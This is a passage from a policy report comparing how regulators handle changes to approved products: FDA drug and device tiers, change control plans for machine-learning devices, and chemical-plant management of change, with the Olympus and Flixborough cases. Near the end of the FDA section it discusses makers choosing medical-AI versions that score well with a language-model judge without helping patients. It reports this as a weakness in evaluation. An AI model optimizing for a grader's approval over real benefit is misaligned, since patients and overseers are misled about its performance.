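| Minimal (minor change) | At once, with a description in the next annual report | Replacing a machine with one of the same design |

The rule sets no numerical thresholds for "substantial", "moderate" and "minimal", but it lists examples under each tier, which should settle many ordinary cases. The FDA can move a type of change to a lighter tier through guidance, without amending the rule.

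The FDA's requirements depend on how large a change is and whether it strengthens or weakens a safeguard. A maker can add a test immediately but has to wait 30 days to relax one, and it can usually strengthen a warning on the label without waiting. By contrast, a nuclear operator needs approval even to make a barrier limit stricter. The FDA's approach avoids delaying improvements, but it works only when the maker and the agency can easily tell that a change is an improvement.

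### What the waiting period adds

A drug maker that wants to relax an impurity limit because the compendium now allows more must send the FDA an explanation, the date of the change, and the same kinds of data required for a major change. Under the eCFR text, the maker may not distribute the drug made under the new limit if the FDA replies within 30 days that the change needs approval or that required information is missing.

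The FDA's reviewers therefore only have to check within a month whether the maker chose the wrong tier or left something out, not whether the new limit is a good idea. This is much less work than a full review, and it can catch a mistake before any patient takes the drug.

If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the maker can start selling the changed product, but the FDA has not approved the change. It can still disapprove the filing later and order the maker to stop distribution. The NRC's 60-day rule for quality assurance programs is weaker because the regulator's silence counts as acceptance.

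The waiting period can't stop a change that the maker wrongly puts in its annual report, since the FDA learns of it only afterwards. The waiting period also works only if the recipient has the power to object. Outsiders may first see a revision of Anthropic's safety policy on the day it takes effect. Publishing the text a month earlier would give them time to criticize it, but nobody could make the company wait for their response.

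### Deciding beforehand which details count

A drug application describes the manufacturing process in detail, but not every detail affects the drug. In November 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, endorsed a way to separate the important details from the rest. The FDA adopted it as *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2021).

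The guideline defines "established conditions" as "legally binding information considered necessary to assure product quality". A manufacturer that changes any of them must make a regulatory filing. Other details are "supportive information", which the manufacturer can change under its own quality system without telling the regulator, although an inspector may check the change later.

The maker proposes which details are established conditions and which tier should apply to each, and gives its reasons. The regulator decides whether to approve the proposal. A manufacturing setting is an established condition if the maker cannot reasonably rule out an effect on quality. The maker then assesses how risky it would be to change that setting.

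Suppose a maker mixes and dries a powder before pressing it into tablets. If the drug breaks down when overheated, the drying temperature should be an established condition. If the maker has tested a wide range of mixing speeds and found no effect on the tablets, it could propose treating the speed as supportive information. Without those tests, it would probably have to make the speed an established condition too.

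Makers can therefore earn more freedom by learning more about their process. Energy Department sites have partly the opposite incentive. Under the drug guideline, a maker may overestimate how well it understands a setting. The regulator's approval of the list gives some protection against this, but the regulator relies heavily on the maker's own studies.

The guideline also allows a maker to agree with the regulator on a plan for a future change. The plan describes the change, the tests the maker will run, and the required results. If the tests succeed, the maker can usually use a lighter tier or get a shorter review. If they fail, the maker must use the ordinary process. Before making the change, the maker must also check whether new information has increased the risk. If it has, the lighter tier no longer applies. The guideline excludes changes that would need new clinical evidence.

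Companies had reasons to want this. ISPE's *ICH Q12 Transformational Product Life Cycle Management* says that regulators around the world could together take more than five years to approve even a simple manufacturing change, and that companies might abandon improvements because of the burden. ISPE is an industry society, so its claims deserve the same caution as the nuclear industry's complaints about license amendments, but the delay is plausible for a drug sold in many countries.

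The law still differs between regions despite agreement on a guideline. RAPS's *FDA issues ICH Q12 final guidance* reports that most comments on the 2018 draft raised concerns that established conditions, or the document for tracking them, did not fit the law in some regions. The final text leaves the definition of established conditions to each region's law, and manufacturers generally do not have to identify them.

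### Devices and the letter to file

Many medical devices reach the US market through a filing called a 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the maker needs a new 510(k) for a major change in the device's intended use, or for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device".

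FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains that a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness requires a new 510(k), even if the effect is an improvement. A maker that redesigns a device to reduce a known risk will probably need one. Drug makers, by contrast, can add safety checks immediately. The difference makes sense because an extra check is unlikely to make a drug worse, whereas a redesigned part can solve one problem and cause another.

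The maker first compares the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, looking for new risks and significant changes in existing ones. It should consider the changes both separately and together. A new risk counts if it would be unacceptable without measures to reduce it. As at Energy Department sites, the maker therefore cannot disregard a new risk because it has added a safeguard.

The manufacturer then tests the change and should reconsider a decision not to submit a new 510(k) if the results are unexpected. But if the risk assessment has already shown that a new 510(k) is necessary, good test results do not remove the requirement.

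Under the guidance, for example, a maker that relabels a single-use device as reusable will probably need a new 510(k). A maker probably won't need one to relabel a reusable device as single-use, or to stop marketing a device for one of its three cleared uses.

If the maker decides that a change doesn't need a new 510(k), it records its reasons and keeps them in its own files rather than sending them to the FDA. The industry calls this record a "letter to file", while FDA guidance calls it "documentation". FDA investigators can ask to see it, and the maker's next 510(k) should describe some of the earlier changes, but that submission may not come for years. Nuclear operators, by contrast, must send the NRC regular summaries.

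For most changes to a cleared device, the maker either waits for FDA clearance or makes the change without notifying the agency. It can also make changes that the agency authorized in advance under a predetermined change control plan, an option that FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) added to the regulations.

### More tiers for the riskiest devices

The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), and their makers have more ways to file a change. The table is based on FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*.

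| Filing | Typical change | When the maker may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | A new use or significant redesign that needs substantial clinical data | After approval, sometimes with advice from an outside panel |
| 180-day supplement | A significant change in materials, components, design or software | After in-depth review and approval |
| Real-time supplement | A minor change in design, software, sterilization or labeling | After the maker and the FDA review it together, usually at a meeting |
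| Special supplement | A stronger warning or an additional quality check | When the FDA confirms that the change qualifies |
| 30-day notice | A new manufacturing method that affects safety or effectiveness | After 30 days, unless the FDA finds the notice inadequate |
| Annual report | An editorial change to the labeling | At once |
| Document to file | Combining two operating procedures into one | At once |

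Device makers cannot use the 30-day notice for design changes. If the FDA finds a notice inadequate but the data meet the requirements for a full filing, it converts the notice into a supplement with a 135-day review, so the maker does not have to start again.

The special supplement resembles the immediate tier for drugs, except that the FDA must first confirm that the change qualifies, so a device maker can't use this tier just by describing a change as an improvement.

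### The Olympus duodenoscope

Doctors pass a duodenoscope, a flexible tube with a camera, through a patient's mouth and into the small intestine. In 2010 Olympus began selling an updated model, the TJF-Q180V, without new FDA clearance. According to MPO's *FDA Claims Olympus Failed to Obtain Clearance for Scopes* (2015), which cites CNN, Olympus had sealed a channel in the device to make it more resistant to infection. The FDA reportedly did not discover the missing filing until late 2013 or early 2014.

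In March 2014 the FDA told Olympus that it needed a 510(k), as Infection Control Today's *FDA Clears Olympus Duodenoscope Design Modifications* reports. According to the FDA database, the application arrived that November and the agency cleared the device in January 2016. By then Olympus had modified the design again to reduce the risk of fluid leaking into the channel, and had added an annual inspection program.

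The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016) quotes a Senate staff report that linked closed-channel duodenoscopes to at least 25 incidents between 2012 and spring 2015, in which at least 250 patients worldwide fell ill with antibiotic-resistant infections. The House committee had obtained an FDA document suggesting that the true number of incidents was higher. The Senate figures cover closed-channel scopes in general and do not show that the seal caused every infection.

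The FDA had few good options by the time it intervened. In its *Updated Information for Healthcare Providers Regarding Duodenoscopes* (2015), the agency said it would not act against Olympus over the device while it reviewed the application, and it did not recommend that hospitals cancel procedures for patients who needed them. If Olympus had been required to notify the FDA in 2010 and wait 30 days, the agency could have asked for a full review before any hospital depended on the new model. Its reviewers might still have missed the problem, because they would not have had the later infection reports.

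Olympus pleaded guilty to failing to file and update reports of serious infections, and agreed to pay an $80 million fine and forfeit another $5 million (Florence 2018, *Failure to Report Adverse Events Results in Criminal Misbranding Settlement*). A former manager also pleaded guilty and later received a year's probation and a $5,000 fine (Medtech Insight, *Adverse-Event Reporting Failure Leads To Guilty Plea For Olympus, Exec*). Because Olympus was not convicted over the missing clearance, its plea did not test whether it had been entitled to sell the redesigned scope without a new 510(k).

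There seems to be no good estimate of how often device makers wrongly decide that they can skip a 510(k). One notorious case is weak evidence of the usual error rate, and the FDA cannot count the mistakes because it doesn't receive the letters in which makers record these decisions. It could have inspectors reassess a random sample of those letters. The agency could more easily count how often it moves drug changes filed with a 30-day wait to the major tier, because it has every filing.

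## Changes approved in advance for machine-learning medical devices

Makers of machine-learning devices can often improve them by retraining the model on more data, but under ordinary FDA rules each significant retraining could require a new submission. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A maker that wanted to retrain its model every few months would have to keep applying or leave a worse model in use.

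In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), submitted with the application to sell a device, the maker describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes later without another submission.

The FDA therefore approves a bounded set of changes and a method for checking them, but not the retrained model, which doesn't exist yet. Under the comparable plan for drugs, the maker usually still has to submit a filing, though a less demanding one. The NRC's proposed programs for checking computer models would be looser in another way, because operators apparently would not have to name the new method in advance.

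### The law and the guidance

The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a maker does not need a new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with its authorized plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't market a weak device by promising to fix it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device it was compared with for clearance.

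The law also requires a company filing a 510(k) to compare its new device with the version of an older device that the FDA authorized, as it was before any changes under a plan. Otherwise the FDA could be judging new devices against versions it had never reviewed.

In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for a plan with three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA kept these parts in the August 2025 edition. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the new edition also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

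### The three parts of a plan

In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends that the description of modifications contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A promise to "improve accuracy" would probably be too vague. The description should also state how often the maker expects to update the device, whether the updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

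The modification protocol is the longest part, and it covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The maker explains how it will collect data that represent the device's patients. It must keep the test data away from the people developing the model, who might otherwise tune the model to those particular cases.
- **Retraining.** The maker identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
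- **Performance tests.** The maker sets the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It compares each new model with both the original and the latest version.
- **Updates.** The maker describes how it will install the new version, revise the labeling, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

The comparison with the original keeps small declines from adding up unnoticed. Developers also learn a little about the test data each time they see a result, so reusing the same data can bias later results. The guidance calls for the maker to explain how it will prevent this.

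In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests will keep the device safe. The maker also considers how the changes might affect each other and what their combined effect would be.

### Retraining a hospital alarm

One hypothetical device in the guidance monitors patients in intensive care. It analyzes signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the device's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, does not fall too far below the original's.

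The guidance uses letters instead of figures. If, for example, the original model detects 90 percent of emergencies and the plan sets a margin of 3 percentage points, the maker has to show, with the statistical confidence the plan requires, that a new model detects more than 87 percent.

The maker retrains the model and finds significantly fewer false alarms. It estimates the new sensitivity at 89 percent, with a confidence interval from 87.5 to 90.5 percent. The whole interval is above 87 percent, so the maker may install the new model. The maker updates the labeling, tells users and records the change in its quality system, but does not need a new submission.

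Now suppose the estimate is 88 percent, with an interval from 86 to 90. The model fails because the data do not rule out a figure below 87 percent. The FDA wants every protocol to commit the maker to recording such a failure and not making the change. The maker cannot decide afterwards that halving false alarms was worth a small loss of sensitivity, even if some doctors would agree.

The maker may repeat a failed test if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault that corrupted the test recordings. This exception is reasonable, but companies have more reason to look for faulty recordings after a failure than after a success, so an inspector should probably read these investigations closely.

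In another version of the example, retraining leaves the false alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to add prediction to the device's approved uses, which requires a new submission because the plan did not mention prediction or include a way to test it.

### Changes that a plan does not cover

The other examples in the guidance follow a similar pattern.

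| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Running it on two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera specifications | Using a thermographic camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes and working with more X-ray machines | Also detecting a collapsed lung |
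| Ultrasound software for shoulders | Detecting abnormalities more accurately | Claiming better performance in a particular group of children |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining it for patients with a particular condition | Doing the same retraining but testing it against a different reference standard |

By law, a planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA generally also wants the device to remain for the same specific conditions and patients, because changes to these are hard to assess beforehand. The X-ray software detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, but the old plan does not cover detecting collapsed lungs because it is a new function.

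The ventilator maker made a different kind of mistake. It carried out the planned change but could not use the planned reference standard, which supplies the correct answers for the test. Under this rule, as under the NRC's eighth criterion, a firm cannot change the method of checking on its own authority.

The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, but suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go. Changes too small to need a submission do not belong in a plan.

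The maker runs the tests, so the plan is only as reliable as the maker's quality system. For the riskiest devices, the FDA must refuse a plan if the maker's manufacturing methods or controls do not meet the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it can refuse on these grounds only if the failure to meet the rules is substantially likely to pose a serious health risk. This weaker check applies to most new AI devices. According to the consultancy Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), 84 of the 86 AI devices the FDA authorized in the second quarter of 2026 came through the 510(k) route.

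### Departing from the plan, or changing it

A maker deviates from its plan if it does not or cannot follow it. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission first. If the maker makes the change without one, the device will generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, which makes it illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A maker may still decide not to make a planned change, or use an ordinary submission instead of the plan.

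Changing the plan itself will generally require a new submission too. If the maker of the alarm wanted to widen the margin from 3 points to 5 after the failed test, it would have to send the FDA the revised plan, preferably with the changes marked, and wait for authorization before trying again. By contrast, Anthropic's board can change both the safeguards in the company's safety policy and the procedure for amending them.

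When a maker submits a new plan or an unplanned change, the FDA wants a summary of the earlier updates made under the old plan, so that it knows what the device now does. It does not intend to review the adequacy of those updates. For a 510(k) device, the summary could be how the agency first learns of an update, unless it has inspected the maker's records or seen the new labeling.

### How many devices have a plan

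Most makers have not used this option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024, or 17 percent. Innolitics found references to plans in 12 of 86 authorizations in the second quarter of 2026, or 14 percent. The counts may not be strictly comparable, but they do not show that use grew quickly after the FDA finalized its guidance.

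Some companies may be starting to use these plans routinely. Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) reports that Anumana, which makes software for analyzing heart recordings, received its second authorized plan in two months. But only three of the 27 devices authorized that April had one.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues, who also found that most makers do not use plans. They call this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. That may be right, but to write a plan, a maker has to know what it will want to change, and how it will test the change, before it has much experience with the device in hospitals. Some changes also would not fit in a plan. In the second quarter of 2026, makers used 12 "special" 510(k)s, a shorter submission for changes to their own devices.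 According to Innolitics, these included changes to patient populations and to the models' outputs.

The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the testing methods, the required performance and how users will learn of updates. Makers can leave out trade secrets. Outsiders also need to know which patients the maker tested the original device on, but *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 77 of 168 summaries reported the patients' sex, race or ethnicity. Without this, a hospital can't tell whether a later version was tested on similar patients.

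### An update to lung diagnosis software

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyzes chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorized it in 2024 along with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan.

The original version used only the scan. The new one adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the results of both models. If these patient details are missing, the software uses the original model alone. This substantial change to how the device works suggests that a bounded plan can still give a maker considerable freedom.

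The researchers ran both versions on scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Original | Updated | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version correctly identified three more of the 83 patients with the disease and correctly ruled it out in three more of the other 217. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the improvement could be due to chance. The plan required only that the new version meet the original performance targets and be no more than 10 points worse than the original, and the update easily met that margin.

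The margin of 10 percentage points is wide for a device that finds only 41 percent of cases. A version that found 32 percent would miss more than a fifth of the patients whom the original detects, yet a large enough study could show that it was within the margin. The maker set the margin in advance from the lower end of the confidence interval for the original's performance, so a less precise study of the original would have justified a more lenient test for its successors.

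Using the same patients makes the two versions easier to compare, but it reveals less about how the update would perform on new patients. The update also found no more cases among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, the hardest group to diagnose, where both versions found only 11.8 percent. The study covers a single update, and some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, so it is better evidence that the process can work than that updates under these plans are generally safe.

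### What critics want from the FDA

*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) describes the "update problem" of whether a regulator should authorize only the version it has reviewed or also let the software learn and adapt. The paper cites several serious criticisms of the FDA's first answer, the 2019 proposal, that predate the current guidance. It also considers how performance may vary over time and between places. The FDA now asks makers that plan different updates for different hospitals to explain which local conditions justify the differences and to label each version accurately.

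*Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticizes current guidance for not specifying how to measure safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes that regulators require devices to stay within set limits, for example on how well their predicted probabilities match what happens to patients. The FDA instead leaves the measures and limits to each plan, explaining that a change suitable for one device may be unsuitable for another. This is sensible given how much devices differ, but it makes the measures and limits depend heavily on each negotiation between the maker and the agency, as Fibresolve's 10-point margin shows.

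A device's performance can also decline without the device being changed, perhaps because hospitals buy new scanners or start treating different patients. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline, which is not a reportable event. The FDA expects makers to monitor their devices and asks whether they have planned how to go back to an earlier version. Under section 515C, the agency may also require a maker to notify it when a device does not work as intended under its change control plan. These measures could cover much of the gap, but only if the change control plan defines a decline clearly enough that the maker has to act on it.

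A newer concern is that makers may use a language model to grade the output of a medical AI and then choose the version with the best grades. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on these plans sets no standard for how accurate such a judge must be. The agency's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices suggests that these judges should be independent and asks how to evaluate an AI supervisor, but it does not say what evidence would justify a change that an AI judge selected. *When evaluation becomes intervention* proposes that makers document a separate clinical evaluation of any such change. It acknowledges that the evidence is early and that the benefits of its proposal still need testing. A separate evaluation would cost more, but without one a maker could follow its protocol exactly and still select a version that scores well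 with the judge but does not help patients.

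## Management of change in chemical plants, where no regulator approves the change

Under a requirement called management of change, a US chemical plant must review almost every change to a hazardous process before making it, but nobody outside the plant has to approve the result or even see it. No regulator authorizes limits on these changes, as the FDA does for a device maker that makes its own changes under a change control plan.

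### The Flixborough bypass

In 1974 a company called Nypro made a raw material for nylon at a plant near the English village of Flixborough. Part of the process heated cyclohexane, a liquid similar to gasoline, to 155°C under pressure and passed it through a row of six reactors. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid flowed downhill.

On March 27 workers found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, and the next morning a manager found a crack about six feet long. Nypro's managers and engineers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart the plant. According to the official inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), nobody at the meeting seems to have thought of the pipe as more than a routine plumbing job. They did not notice that its two ends would be at different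 heights.

The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The engineers checked that it could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would withstand the pressure. But the openings were at different heights, so the bypass had to bend, and it had a flexible bellows at each end. The pressure put a sideways load on the bellows, which they were not designed to take, and a thrust of about 38 tonnes tended to buckle the pipe at its bends.

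Nobody calculated these forces or consulted the manufacturer's guide, which warned against using bellows in this way without proper support. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. Workers finished building the pipe by the evening of March 29. They tested the installed bypass for leaks, but at a pressure below the level at which the plant's safety valves would open.

On Saturday, June 1, the bypass ruptured, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a huge vapor cloud that exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged more than 1,800 houses. Many more people would have been on site on a weekday.

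Some experts argued that a smaller pipe had failed first. The inquiry rejected this because it depended on a long series of improbable events, though it conceded that its own explanation was also improbable.

The inquiry did not think anyone had knowingly taken a risk. It attributed the mistakes largely to the desire to restart production and to the absence of a works engineer, because Nypro had not replaced the one who left early in the year. None of the engineers under him was a professionally qualified mechanical engineer, and the two most senior managers were chemical engineers. They could have called a more senior engineer at another company, who told the inquiry he would have kept the plant shut until staff had inspected the other reactors and knew the cause of the crack.

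Engineers Ireland describes management of change as the most widely recognized development to follow the disaster. The inquiry recommended that companies design and test modifications to the same standards as the original plant. It also recommended that, after any significant modification to a hazardous pressure system, a person the authorities recognized as competent inspect the system before the plant used it again. But the US version of management of change, introduced 18 years after the disaster, lets the employer choose who reviews a change.

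### What a US plant must do before a change

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) created the management-of-change requirement in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). It applies to processes that involve large amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas.

Paragraph (l) of OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", defined as one that satisfies the design specification. A plant can therefore replace a worn valve without a review if the new valve meets the same specification. This exception relies on a complete specification. If the specification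 gives the valve's size and pressure rating but omits the metal, a valve made of an unsuitable alloy could pass as a replacement in kind.

The employer's procedures must cover five subjects before any other change. The Flixborough bypass would have done badly on all of them.

| What the employer must address | The Flixborough bypass |
|---|---|
| The technical basis for the change | The engineers did calculations for a straight pipe but not for the bent one they built |
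| The effect on safety and health | The meeting did not discuss possible design problems |
| Changes to operating procedures | At least one technician let the pressure rise above its working level during startups, which was safe in the original plant but put more force on the bypass |
| How long the change will last | The bypass was temporary, but was still in place two months later |
| Who has to authorize it | Nobody on site had the qualifications to judge the design |

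The last row shows a limit of the US rule. It would have required Nypro to decide who had to authorize the bypass, but Nypro could have named one of the managers who had already agreed to it.

Unlike the Energy Department's rules on temporary permissions, the OSHA rule has no provision for what happens when a temporary change's planned period ends.

After authorizing a change, the plant must train the affected workers before startup and update its process safety information and operating procedures where necessary. If the change is significant enough to alter the process safety information, the plant must also carry out a pre-startup safety review to confirm that the construction matches the design, adequate procedures are in place, and the workers have finished their training. In a letter interpreting the rule, OSHA (1996) explained that a slight modification may not need the pre-startup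 review but must still go through management of change.

The chemical rule is broader than the nuclear rule in one respect, because a nuclear operator can screen out a change that does not affect its safety analysis. But the chemical rule has no equivalent of the eight nuclear criteria. The employer must consider how the change affects safety, but it does not have to ask a regulator, whatever it concludes. It must still document that its equipment complies with accepted good engineering practice, a minimum standard that the Flixborough bypass would not have met.

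Two other requirements give the plant a chance to catch a bad review later. A team must update the plant's hazard analysis at least every five years, and the employer must audit its own compliance at least every three years. The audit team needs only one person who knows the process, and that person can be an employee. OSHA can inspect the plant and penalize violations, but it does not routinely receive the reviews.

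### A review completed after the valves were running

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but cannot enforce rules. One of its most detailed accounts of a failed review is *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), about a plant in Louisiana.

The plant used two reboilers, heat exchangers in which hot water heated liquid propane. Both originally ran at the same time, and a pressure relief valve on the column they served protected them. In 2001 the plant's owner, Williams, installed new valves so that workers could shut off and clean one reboiler while the other kept running. But closing the new valves also cut that reboiler off from the relief valve.

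Williams carried out the management of change review only after the plant was running with the new valves. Six departments had to consider the safety implications by ticking "yes", "no" or "n/a" on a checklist. The reviewers indicated that the valves did not need to be locked open, and nobody identified the danger of excess pressure.

By June 2013 one reboiler had been out of use for 16 months. Propane had got into it, possibly through a leak, and there was no gauge to show this. A supervisor investigating a drop in the flow of hot water probably opened the water valves on the idle reboiler. The trapped propane expanded, and the reboiler exploded about three minutes later. Two workers died and 167 people reported injuries.

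In the 12 years between the installation and the explosion, Williams missed several chances to correct the mistake. It did not properly carry out actions from its hazard analyses or recommendations from an engineering contractor that had examined its pressure relief systems. It also added seals to lock some valves in position, but did not adequately review that change either.

As with the sensors on the 737 MAX, the company had not altered the part that became dangerous, in this case the reboiler, but the reboiler had lost its protection. An outside reviewer might have noticed this, though one who saw only the completed checklist might not have. If Williams had needed an outsider's approval, it would at least have been harder to leave the review until after the change.

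The CSB concluded that Williams had treated the review as a way to satisfy the regulations rather than to find hazards. It also noted that the regulations do not state that a review is meant to identify and control new hazards. They only require the employer to consider the effect on safety and health. The same weakness appears elsewhere in US process safety law. ISHN's *Vulnerable equipment, complacent safety culture led to Tesoro refinery tragedy* quotes the CSB's complaint after a 2010 refinery accident that a company could identify a type of damage to its steel without having to install steel that resists it.

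### Changes that nobody recognized as changes

A plant reviews only what its staff recognize as a change. *Management of Change*, a 2001 CSB safety bulletin, describes two accidents in which workers improvised a response to an unusual problem.

The first was at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in November 1998. A storm cut the power while a large drum was about 7 percent full of hot, tarry oil. The pipes then clogged, so the operators could not cool the drum in the usual way and let it stand overnight. The next day the outside of the drum felt cool, and sensors on its surface read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum. The supervisor and operators decided it was safe to open.

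Only the material next to the walls had cooled. When workers opened the drum, hot petroleum vapor escaped and caught fire, killing six people. A calculation of the heat loss would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, but no engineer attended the meeting where they decided to open it. After a similar problem in 1996, an internal team had recommended a procedure for partly filled drums, but the refinery had not finished writing it.

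The second accident happened at a CONDEA Vista detergent plant in Baltimore in October 1998. Sludge had blocked a reactor about three months after the company changed its catalyst. A chemist and an engineer recommended adding water, although the sludge gave off heat when it reacted with water. The day shift supervisor then left a one-line instruction to use steam. He meant a short burst, but the night shift applied steam continuously, and the reactor exploded, injuring four people.

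The crews had time to get advice in both cases. The board recommended that plants define safe limits for temperatures, pressures and other conditions, and train workers to ask for a review when they have to go outside those limits. Defined limits make a change easier to recognize, because an operator can compare a reading with a number instead of deciding whether an improvised fix is important enough to count.

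The exemption for replacements in kind can also keep old designs in use. In 2005, a drum at the Texas City refinery released flammable material directly into the air, and an explosion killed 15 people. The refinery's previous owner had replaced the drum with an identical one in 1997, according to the CSB's *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management*. The owner did not connect the new drum to a flare, which would have burned off the escaping material, although its own standards recommended doing so during a major modification of this kind. An identical drum would seem to qualify as a replacement in kind, so the federal rule gave the owner little reason to reconsider a design from the 1950s. The FAA's changed product rule deals with old designs more directly, because it starts from current standards.

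### Changes to staff and budgets

OSHA's rule does not list staffing among the changes that need a review. Yet the departure of the works engineer at Flixborough arguably contributed as much to the explosion as the choice of pipe, and the inquiry recommended special care with decisions made while an important post is vacant. After Texas City, the CSB recommended requiring management of change reviews for organizational changes.

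OSHA addressed organizational changes in a 2009 memorandum. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that employers must review these changes insofar as they relate to the chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities that the rule covers. Mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts can all qualify. The article's guess is that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers have read the memorandum.

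The qualification is reasonable, since few people would want a safety review each time a plant hires an accountant. But it leaves the plant to decide whether losing an experienced engineer affects its procedures, which may be hardest to judge after the engineer has left. An AI developer could similarly halve the team that tests its models without changing the text of its safety framework.

### The UK offshore rule

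The UK regulates offshore oil and gas installations more strictly, under a system it introduced after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Before an installation can operate, the regulator must accept the operator's safety case, a document that identifies the major hazards and explains how the operator controls them. Under the 2015 offshore safety case regulations, an operator that wants to make a material change to its safety case must normally submit the revision at least three months ahead and wait for the regulator to accept it. The operator can make smaller revisions on its own.

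Offshore operators therefore have a baseline that an outsider has accepted, which US chemical plants lack. But the operator is still the first to judge whether a revision is material. If Williams had run an offshore platform and considered its new valves a routine improvement, it might not have submitted the change. The UK rule probably catches changes that a company knows are large more reliably than small ones whose importance it has missed.

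### Whether self-run review works

The accident figures are mildly encouraging, but they are weak evidence about management of change in particular. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has a parallel rule to protect people and the environment around chemical plants, counted 147 reportable accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026). The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, says that its members' unplanned releases fell by 22 percent between 2017 and 2024. Critics cite a count by the environmental group Earthjustice of 90 deaths and more than 19,000 injuries between 2004 and 2020. The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters* reports both the council's figure and Earthjustice's count.

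These figures do not separate accidents that followed a badly reviewed change from other accidents. Plants also had to review their changes throughout the period, so the decline cannot show how many accidents would have happened without the reviews. The CSB investigates accidents, so its cases leave out the reviews that prevented one. At Geismar, a bad review went 12 years without causing an accident, so a plant with a good safety record may still have many bad reviews in its files.

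Having outsiders check a sample of completed reviews would be more informative. Recent changes to the EPA's rule might have provided some evidence of this kind. The rule's section on management of change, 40 CFR 68.75, closely follows OSHA's, as the text in J. J. Keller's *Management of change* shows. In 2024 the EPA added other requirements to the rule, including third-party audits at some plants. The additions due to take effect in May 2027, listed in Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), do not include management of change.

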